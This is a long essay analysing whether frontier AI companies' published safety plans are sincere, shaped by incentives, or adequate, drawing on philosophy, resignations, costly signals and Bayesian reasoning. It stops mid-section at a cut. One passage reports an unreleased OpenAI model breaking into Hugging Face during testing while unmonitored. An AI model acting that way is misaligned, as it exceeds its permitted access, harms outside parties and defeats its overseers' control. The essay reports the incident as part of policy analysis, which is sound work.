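# Do AI companies believe their safety plans, and would the plans work? Separating insincerity from inadequacy

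## Company safety plans and the three questions asked of them

A safety plan is a published document in which an AI company says how it will keep its most capable models from causing severe harm. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began publishing such plans in 2023. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025 version) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026 version), which covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind. At least twelve companies had a plan by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Naver and G42 are among the companies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates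 AI models. Lawmakers have since built on the plans in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI.

People who argue about AI companies' safety plans ask whether their writers believe them, whether incentives have distorted that belief, and whether the plans would work. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), mixed several of these questions together in a comment on a long Google DeepMind paper about technical safety. Ruthenis was sure that people write such papers in good faith, but noted that the papers never seemed to recommend anything seriously at odds with racing ahead. Ruthenis also pointed to a "rather convenient" core assumption, roughly that AI progress will come without sudden jumps, and suspected that if a published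 plan ever got in the way of building more capable models, the company would ignore it, find a loophole or amend it. Ruthenis was inclined to disregard the documents and asked other readers whether that was a mistake.

### What the plans contain

In each plan, a company names in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for each, tests its models, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of that year's versions, found that the three companies watched for much the same things: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that does AI research by itself. All three concentrated more on misuse, where a person uses the model to cause harm, than on misalignment, where the model itself pursues harmful aims.

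OpenAI's rules for biology and chemistry show how such a plan works. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests first. If it wants more evidence, specialists do slower work, such as running laboratory studies or trying to draw the capability out of the model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reads the results and makes a recommendation, which top management can accept or reject. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.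 OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Google relies on early-warning tests, with an alert threshold meant to trigger before a model reaches each critical capability level. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's policy once worked in much the same way, with graded "AI Safety Levels" and, as GovAI recounts, a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy with a new layout in February 2026, describing it as a voluntary framework (Anthropic 2026). One column of the current text lists what Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do, and another lists what the whole industry ought to do, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to do alone.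 A model can meet one threshold, for AI that automates AI research, by doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months.

OpenAI (2026) also issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May to align its practices with Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. There are also longer strategy texts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic, the company he runs, has taken. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a chain of defences: isolated test environments during research, monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. The paper that provoked Ruthenis is also a strategy text. Strategy texts mostly explain and argue, which is honest only if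 the author believes the argument, while frameworks mostly make promises, which are honest only if someone intends to keep them.

Some critics want stronger plans. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, welcomed the clearer structure but found the directions on misalignment inadequate and saw little real commitment in a text that set no level of assurance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the latest Google version an improvement but said it still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Others distrust safety talk from the companies altogether. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes officials such as the White House adviser David Sacks, who suspect "regulatory capture", meaning rules that incumbents shape to protect their own lead, and businesses that fear losing access to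 cheaper open models. Some of these sceptics would not accept METR as a neutral evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new regulation and added that the proposals would be good for Amodei's business.

### Sincerity, bias and adequacy

*Sincerity* means believing what one asserts and intending to do what one promises. Any judgment of sincerity must specify whose. Ruthenis judged that the researchers who write the documents mean what they say, but that the company that publishes them probably regards them as public relations. A company has no single mind, so doubting its sincerity means doubting the people with the power to decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate.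 A drafter can sincerely write "we will delay" while the executive who would have to order the delay does not intend to.

*Bias* concerns how a belief came about. The relevant kind is motivated reasoning, in which a wish for a certain conclusion steers someone's thinking, usually without their noticing. A rough test is whether the same people, with the same evidence, would have reached the same view if their shares and their standing had depended on the opposite one. Ruthenis remarked that the documents never clash with racing. Motivated reasoning could produce that pattern, but so could a company shelving its inconvenient drafts, or the convenient assumption being true. One reader took up the last possibility in a reply to Ruthenis, which moved the discussion from how the documents' writers had reasoned to the merits of the plan. The reader argued that the assumption was reasonably likely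 to hold, but not likely enough to rest a safety case on.

*Adequacy* is whether a plan, if followed, would bring the risk down to a stated level, regardless of what the company believes about the plan. The companies define that level loosely. OpenAI wants risk "sufficiently" minimised. Google wants it at an "acceptable level" and concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and grants that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Two readers can agree on every fact about a plan and still disagree about its adequacy if one wants the chance of catastrophe below one in a million and the other would accept any risk lower than competitors pose. Reviewers have to set the level before they rate the plans. Ruthenis gave no real verdict on adequacy, and only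 remarked in passing that Google's plan amounted to standard methods plus "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI.

### Compliance, and the words "if followed"

Ruthenis's last suspicion, that a company would drop its plan when the plan became inconvenient, is about *compliance*, or whether the company does what its plan says. People often bring compliance into arguments about other questions. For example, critics call a plan worthless when they mean that nobody will follow it, while defenders argue that a plan is serious because the company has followed it so far.

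In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic listed places where it had not followed the policy to the letter (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety buffer mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged the danger minimal in every case, and its remedies included lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. A three-day delay is almost no evidence about whether anyone believed in the policy. The weak tests matter more, since a threshold protects nobody if the test understates what the model can do, but because they were lapses, they reflect more on the company's conduct than on the policy's design.

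Whether a company has complied with its safety plan can be a matter of judgment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that, contrary to Anthropic's reading, those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The yearly outside review that Anthropic promises will not settle whether the policy works, because the company limits it to procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

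The words "if followed" mean that the assessor judges a plan's adequacy by the risk that would remain if the company did everything in it, whether or not the company actually does. Neither harm that follows a breach nor a quiet year in which everyone ignored the plan proves whether its design is good.

Real events can be hard to sort this way. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI's rules required monitoring at that stage, the company broke them; otherwise, the plan was inadequate. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework and made new monitoring mandatory for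 its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. This suggests that it thought the rules were at least part of the problem.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days after that, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. OpenAI followed its own halt rule if it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard before it let development continue, but the rule is adequate only if those safeguards hold.

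"If followed" also leaves open which companies follow the plan. Google says that its adoption of certain measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A plan may therefore be adequate if every frontier developer follows a similar one, but inadequate if only one company does.

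There is a similar gap over which version of the plan a company has to follow. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI meets those conditions, it can loosen its safeguards and still comply. Ruthenis grouped ignoring a plan, using a loophole and amending the text into one suspicion, but only ignoring the plan is clearly a failure to comply. Someone who objects to a loophole or an amendment has to argue something else, perhaps that the plan is inadequate because one so easy to loosen cannot hold the risk down, or that the company was insincere because it meant all along to loosen it.

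Not all recent events fit the suspicion. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 30 November 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause appears costly, but it is narrower than a pause in development, and a company may pause voluntarily, without its plan requiring it to.

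### Eight combinations

Leaving compliance aside, the three questions allow eight combinations of answers. The companies in the table are imaginary. When the author is insincere, "biased" describes the author's private view of the danger, because the author has no belief in the plan that could be biased.

| Sincere? | Biased? | Adequate? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The authors weigh the evidence fairly, believe the plan will hold, and are right. |
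| Yes | No | No | The authors weigh the evidence fairly, but the model has an ability that no available test can reveal. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A team with a launch date talks itself into a convenient assumption, which happens to be true. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A team with a launch date talks itself into trusting filters that attackers can get round. |
| No | No | Yes | A company that sees the danger clearly copies a rival's strong plan to please regulators and does not mean to keep it. |
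| No | No | No | Managers know from their own tests that the safeguards fail, and publish the plan anyway. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Executives whose shareholdings have persuaded them that the danger is a myth sign, for show, a plan that their engineers designed well. |
| No | Yes | No | Executives whose shareholdings have persuaded them that the danger is a myth sign a hollow plan that publicists drafted. |

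Debates about the companies tend to assume either honest authors with a good plan or cynical authors with a bad one, and the other combinations get less attention than they deserve. Fair-minded authors who are wrong are the hardest for a critic to catch, because there is no lie to expose and no motive to point at. Pachocki's explanation of the unmonitored model, taken at face value, describes this kind of error, though it cannot rule out that a wish to keep training on schedule contributed. A team whose convenient assumption is true is also awkward for critics. If AI progress does come without sudden jumps, Google DeepMind's researchers were right to assume so, whatever drew them to the idea.

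A company could also copy a strong plan without intending to follow it. The plan would protect people if someone made the company follow it, which a regulator or court could do without changing executives' minds.

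## Whether the authors believe the plan, and how outsiders can tell

### Lying, misleading and not caring

People can be insincere about a safety plan in several ways, and each leaves different evidence. On the usual account, someone lies by asserting what they believe to be false in order to deceive. Someone who promises to halt a project without intending to halt it is also lying, about their intention.

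People can also mislead with true statements. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September 2026 interview in which the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost at once. By Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". In an on-stage interview the year before, he had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Someone could sincerely describe a 25% chance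 as not all that high, but few viewers would guess the number from that description. If Amodei still held that estimate and knew how viewers would take his words, he misled them without saying anything false about the risk.

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another kind of insincerity. Unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to steer people away from it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether the words are true as long as they have the right effect, and some of them may be true. Corporate safety statements are an obvious place to look for this. In 2024 OpenAI twice told the public that it would not release a model that crossed a "medium" risk threshold until it had put sufficient safeguards in place. But its framework at the time allowed it to release models that scored medium and held back only those that scored higher. OpenAI probably wasn't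 lying deliberately, since anyone could look up the framework and the company had little to gain. Perhaps nobody checked the statement against the framework before publishing it, which would be close to the indifference Frankfurt described, but outsiders couldn't distinguish that from an honest mistake that someone later copied.

A single plan can contain both predictions, such as "these filters will stop a novice from making a weapon", and promises, such as "we will halt development". Some sentences are hard to classify. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He could be making a promise or predicting how Anthropic's leaders would behave. Outsiders would also find it hard to hold anyone to this statement, because they cannot observe the change of mind that would trigger it. OpenAI's halt rule is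 easier to check because it applies when a model reaches the Critical threshold, although OpenAI itself judges when that has happened.

### Whose belief counts

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what it means for a group to believe something. The simplest is that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. This fits companies poorly, because most employees have no say over the safety plan and may never have read it. On Margaret Gilbert's account, a group believes what its members have jointly committed to accept as the group's view.

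Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that joint acceptance makes it too easy for a company to avoid lying. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company know smoking is dangerous but agree, for the sake of profit, to adopt the position that it is safe. By Gilbert's account, the company now believes smoking is safe, so its advertisements are sincere. Lackey thinks the company is plainly lying. In her view, a group believes something when a significant share of its operative members, those with the authority to decide on the matter, believe it for reasons that fit together. A group lies when it states something it believes, in this sense, to be false, with the intention to deceive.

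For a safety plan, the operative members are mainly the executives who approve the text and would have to order a halt. If they disbelieve the plan, the company is insincere, even if the drafters were honest. The reverse case, in which the executives believe the plan and the staff doubt it, may be more common. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, has guessed that Anthropic's leaders think the danger from misalignment is about five times smaller than he does, and that the opinionated members of its alignment science team are closer to his view. If he is right, a reassuring statement approved by the leaders is sincere by Lackey's test, even if the employees who study the problem most closely would not endorse it.

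Lackey also requires that the reasons fit together. One executive might trust a plan because she expects AI progress to slow down soon, and another because he expects AI to soon be clever enough to solve the safety problem for us. Both would say the plan will work, but Lackey would deny that the company believes it, because their reasons contradict each other. Some executives may also sign a plan without forming any view of it, which would be Frankfurt's indifference at the level of a company.

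### Three beliefs that people confuse

"They believe in their plan" can mean that the company's leaders think AI is dangerous, that they think this plan is the best available, or that they think it is enough. People easily mistake one of these beliefs for another, partly because the first makes the other two sound more credible.

Roger Dearnaley gave an example in a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose you think the chance of a good outcome is roughly 80% if your company builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. An executive who accepted these figures would sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that the company's plan is the best available. But the executive would also expect the plan to end badly about one time in five, and few people would consider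 a plan with those odds adequate.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same distinction as a critic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where he writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Amodei's account of how Anthropic's work leads to a good outcome is mostly comparative. He argues that a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if that company did not exist. He also says that people can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. Neither claim commits him to the third belief, that Anthropic's present plan is enough.

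In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sets out to describe the risks of powerful AI "squarely and without illusions" and to begin a battle plan against them. Greenblatt read the essay as strongly implying that Anthropic "has this covered", meaning that the company would not be imposing unreasonable risk if it went ahead with a small lead over its competitors that it could use to be careful. Greenblatt disagrees about the risk, and he expects that many of Anthropic's alignment, safety and security staff do too. He thinks it is unhealthy for a company to sound confident if its own people believe that the risk would be very high even with a lead.

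Greenblatt charges that Amodei's essay is misleading, not that Amodei lied. The charge depends on two facts that outsiders do not have. The first is what Amodei believes about Anthropic's readiness. If he thinks the problem is manageable, the essay reflects his view, and the dispute is about who is right. The second is what Anthropic's staff think. Greenblatt has expectations about their views but has not measured them, which Anthropic could do with an anonymous survey of its safety researchers. Amodei could also point to the essay's wording. It expresses deep belief in "our ability to prevail", which seems to mean humanity's ability rather than Anthropic's.

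### Earlier warnings, outside experts and resignations

Much of the public argument about sincerity has concerned the first belief. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their models were dangerous, the Associated Press asked what they had to gain. Its article, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), pointed to the approaching midterm elections and to the money the companies and their investors could make from stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models.

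Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against three theories about why AI companies warn of danger: that they want to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. He calls all three clearly false.

Part of his evidence is that some of the warnings are older than the companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a discussion whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked on the *80,000 Hours* podcast about his safety work and about getting rival organisations to cooperate before competition eroded their caution. He could not have invented these concerns in 2013 to sell shares in 2026. So his belief in the danger is very likely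 genuine, or at least began that way. People do change their minds over thirteen years, sometimes while repeating the same words. This record also covers only Amodei, and anyone vouching for other executives would need their records too.

Alexander also compares the companies' warnings with the views of people who have no company to promote. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked at Google until 2023, and Yoshua Bengio both began warning the public that year. They had shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning with Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. His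 view is evidence against the idea that owning an AI company makes people raise the alarm.

This evidence is a good reason to reject the idea that nobody would believe such things unless paid to. It is weaker evidence of whether a particular executive believes them. The researchers would have given the same answers whether or not Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meant what he said, and an insincere executive could repeat what respected scientists say.

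Resignations are better evidence for outsiders, because the people who resign have seen a company from the inside and often give something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining (the first stage of a model's training) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on leaving that "neither company is acting responsibly". The political scientist Ian Bremmer doubted this conclusion, replying that he was surprised anyone could reach such a definitive one "after six weeks on the job" (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*).

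Even if Bremmer is right about Coxon's time at Anthropic, the resignation is strong evidence of what Coxon believes. It is poor evidence of what his former managers believe, so Alexander's use of it needs care. People who give up a fortune because they think AI may kill everyone help show that insiders can sincerely believe in that danger. But many of them left because they thought the company's approach was not good enough, which counts against the idea that people inside the companies generally think the plans are enough. The same person can have doubts about a company and still think it sincere. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026 with doubts about its effect on the world, writes in Zarkesh (2026), *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, that its founding premise was sincere.

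People who worry about AI also join AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on the risks of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. His decision suggests that at least some of them see value in working there. Public explanations for joining deserve the same scrutiny as parting letters. Carlsmith (2025) says in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he speaks only for himself, and discloses that he showed the text to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

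Alexander's evidence makes a strong case that several leaders, and many of their critics, sincerely think AI is dangerous. It does not show that the leaders think their safety plans are enough. Amodei could not have had a view on Anthropic's plan in 2013, and Grace and colleagues did not ask researchers to rate one. Alexander is answering people who say the danger is a marketing story, and his evidence suits that purpose, but defending a particular plan would require different evidence.

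### Internal records and conduct

Private records are useful because people have less reason to perform for colleagues than for the public. Alexander quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* account of an early debate inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept returning to how it could raise money and win.

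The presentation is good evidence that some people at OpenAI took the danger seriously when there was little publicity to gain from it. The remarks attributed to Brockman are weaker evidence, since they rest on one participant's memory of a dispute years earlier. Even if Hedley remembers them exactly, Brockman may have asked how to win because he thought winning was the way to keep AI safe. The story does suggest that OpenAI's leaders disagreed, in which case it may make no sense to ask what "OpenAI" believed in 2017. The dispute also predates the safety plans by six years. Messages between the executives who approved a current plan would be the most useful records for judging it, but these usually stay private unless a lawsuit or a leak reveals them.

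Without such records, critics often compare what executives do with what they say they believe. Soares argues that Anthropic's behaviour makes little sense given the worldview its leaders express. Leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity. They justify building it anyway by saying they cannot stop the race and can run it more safely than others. Soares says he isn't sure what the right course is in such circumstances, but he is confident that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He thinks Anthropic's leaders are falling short of that duty.

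Other critics compare what Amodei tells different audiences. In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, he described long-term risks as "abstract and distant" and suggested that lawmakers approach them through more imminent risks. The critics find this hard to reconcile with his expectation that very powerful AI was only years away.

People's conduct may not match their words for several reasons. They may not believe what they say. They may believe it but think that sounding a loud alarm would backfire, as Amodei may have judged when he wrote for senators. Or they may believe it but lack the courage to act on it, like smokers who know that smoking is killing them. Soares's argument is strongest as a charge of failing to live up to a belief, as his title suggests. To use it as evidence of insincerity, a critic would have to show that someone who believed what Anthropic's leaders say would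 have acted differently, but believers disagree about what to do.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers a coherent plan from the same company's conduct. CA23 thinks Anthropic's "revealed strategy" is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that it would finish the rapid improvement of AI by AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else. CA23 considers this strategy deeply flawed and doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead. If this reading is correct, Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe in a plan that they have not fully described in public. Soares and CA23 can interpret largely the same behaviour so differently because conduct reflects beliefs, aims and circumstances together.

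The comparison works better when the claim is narrow enough to check. Amodei has said that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies and that it was never intended to burden smaller ones. David Sacks replied that a sample bill from Anthropic's lobbyists defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ calculations, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on public reactions to the companies' proposals. Sacks said that today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, and that even the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. If his figures are right, the sample bill would cover companies that Amodei said he did not want to burden. That could mean that Amodei was insincere, that the lobbyists had a different aim from his, or that someone copied an out-of-date number. Sacks chose the first explanation. What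 Anthropic does about the number should help show which one is right.

### Costly acts

Sincere and insincere companies can both easily say they believe their safety plans, so outsiders look for acts that require a sacrifice. Such an act, called a costly signal, is evidence of a belief or aim because someone without it would be less willing to make the sacrifice. How much the act should change an observer's mind depends on how much more likely it is from someone who has the belief or aim than from someone who doesn't.

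Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a company is sincere about safety and that it is merely strategic, meaning that it wants to look careful for other reasons. The company then does something expensive. The observer thinks that a sincere company would have done it with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the company is sincere:

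(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

An observer who started at 50% should move to 67%, and one who started at 20% should move to about 33%, so two people can read the same act correctly and still disagree. If a strategic company would have been just as likely as a sincere one to act, the act is not evidence of sincerity, however much money it cost. The calculation also leaves out executives who are both sincere and strategic. The investor Gavin Baker saw this mixture in Amodei, whom he thought surely sincere about regulation that would also help his business.

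Anthropic offered a test case on 30 November 2026 when, besides holding back the release of some models, it delayed the pretraining of its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. He denied that any incident had caused the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

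Commenters on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. One of them, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and the delay is weak evidence of its sincerity. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know whether Anthropic had the chips, data and staff ready to begin in November, and what it did with the chips afterwards. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and they might be able to check. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expected someone inside the company to blow the whistle if the delay were a sham.

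A third commenter, Afterimage, argued that faking a pause now would gain Anthropic very little and waste the trust it has built up, so Afterimage did not expect Amodei to do it unless superintelligence was only months away. This is a good reason to think the pause is real, but a weaker reason to think it is sincere, because a strategic company that wanted to save its credibility for later would also make its early pauses real.

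The delay may also have benefited Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company's stock market debut. One day's rise can have many causes, and Anthropic's leaders may not have expected it. But if they thought investors would welcome a show of caution, a strategic company would have been more likely to delay. Raising the invented probability of that from 0.3 to 0.5 takes the observer only from 50% to about 55%. However, Dearnaley pointed out that the delay came with other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from building capabilities to safety. Several sacrifices together are harder to explain as theatre, although they are not fully independent evidence if a single publicity campaign could have produced them all.

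The delay is evidence that Anthropic holds the first belief, that AI is dangerous. It does not prove the third, confidence in its safety measures, because Amodei's explanation amounts to an admission that those measures as they stood were not good enough for the company's next model. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Anthropic's leaders believe that six weeks of work will be enough.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges Anthropic's record of sacrifices as mixed. The company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes does not, and at other times it has no real choice, for reasons that are hard to see. Outsiders can't infer what a company believes from an act it had no choice about.

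Eight days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI took a competitive risk by publishing data on its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released perplexity figures for 13 of them, going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test data had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The data included a model that OpenAI was using only internally. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but said that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

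OpenAI seems to have made a real sacrifice by publishing its figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for making it and urged Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in protest, remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic had. When close rivals could do the same and do not, observers have some reason to think the disclosure was not an automatic business decision.

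Releasing the figures may also have benefited the company. Pachocki wants perplexity to become a standard measure across the industry, and a company gains influence when others adopt its measure. Figures that show a sudden acceleration may also impress investors. The data also reveal less than they appear to. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity covers only pretraining, which leaves out at least half the picture. He adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into units differently and learn from different data. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but agreed it was possible.

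Like Anthropic's delay, the disclosure is better evidence about the danger than about the plan. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and not cross it until their monitoring and security have reached specific milestones. An executive who says this probably thinks AI is getting dangerous quickly, and probably doesn't think companies' current protections would be enough for the next models. Outsiders can't tell from the disclosure whether OpenAI's leaders believe in the Preparedness Framework.

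### The pledge of 20% of compute

Broken promises seem to be the clearest evidence of insincerity, and critics of OpenAI often cite one from July 2023. The company had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had obtained by then on the problem, spread over those four years. Compute, or computing power, is the scarcest resource in AI research.

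In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team its promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests. When US senators asked about the pledge later that year, OpenAI replied that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that the company was still upholding it.

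Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on how one reads it. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which became a small part of its total as it bought more, but many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all its computing power. Many people also thought the compute was for the Superalignment team. In the announcement, OpenAI called that team its main research bet but said that many teams would contribute, which gives some support to its reply to the senators. However, the reply treats the pledge as covering safety work in general, while the original promise was about aligning superintelligence, which is narrower. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge as literally written. If *Fortune*'s report is right, the company has already broken the pledge as most people understood it, and probably as Leike and Sutskever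 understood it.

None of this settles whether the pledge was sincere in July 2023. The executives may have meant it and changed their minds when ChatGPT's customers needed the same chips. Sutskever and Leike may have meant it while the managers who allocated the chips did not, which again raises the question of who counts as an operative member. Someone may have chosen the wording because it made the pledge sound bigger than it was, which would make it misleading from the start. Or OpenAI may have announced the figure before anyone had worked out how to supply the chips, which would be indifference in Frankfurt's sense. A broken promise is somewhat more likely to have been insincere than a kept one, so the episode should lower an observer's confidence in OpenAI's pledges. But companies also break promises they once meant to keep, which is why courts testing whether someone honestly held an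 opinion look at what the person believed when they spoke.

The same goes for OpenAI's statement to the senators that the commitment had "always" covered the whole company. That is a claim about what its executives intended in July 2023. Budgets and messages from that month would be far better evidence of their intent than how the company used its chips a year later.

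## How incentives change belief without dishonesty

Budgets and messages from July 2023 might show that OpenAI's executives meant their pledge, but not how they came to think that four years of work could solve the problem. People sometimes arrive at a belief partly because they want it to be true, and then state it sincerely. Psychologists study this by giving people a reason to prefer one answer and measuring how that affects their judgment.

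### From a wish to a belief

The standard account of this process comes from the social psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes wanting to reach an accurate conclusion from wanting to reach a particular one. People who want a particular conclusion cannot simply decide to believe it. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but what they want to believe affects what they put into it.

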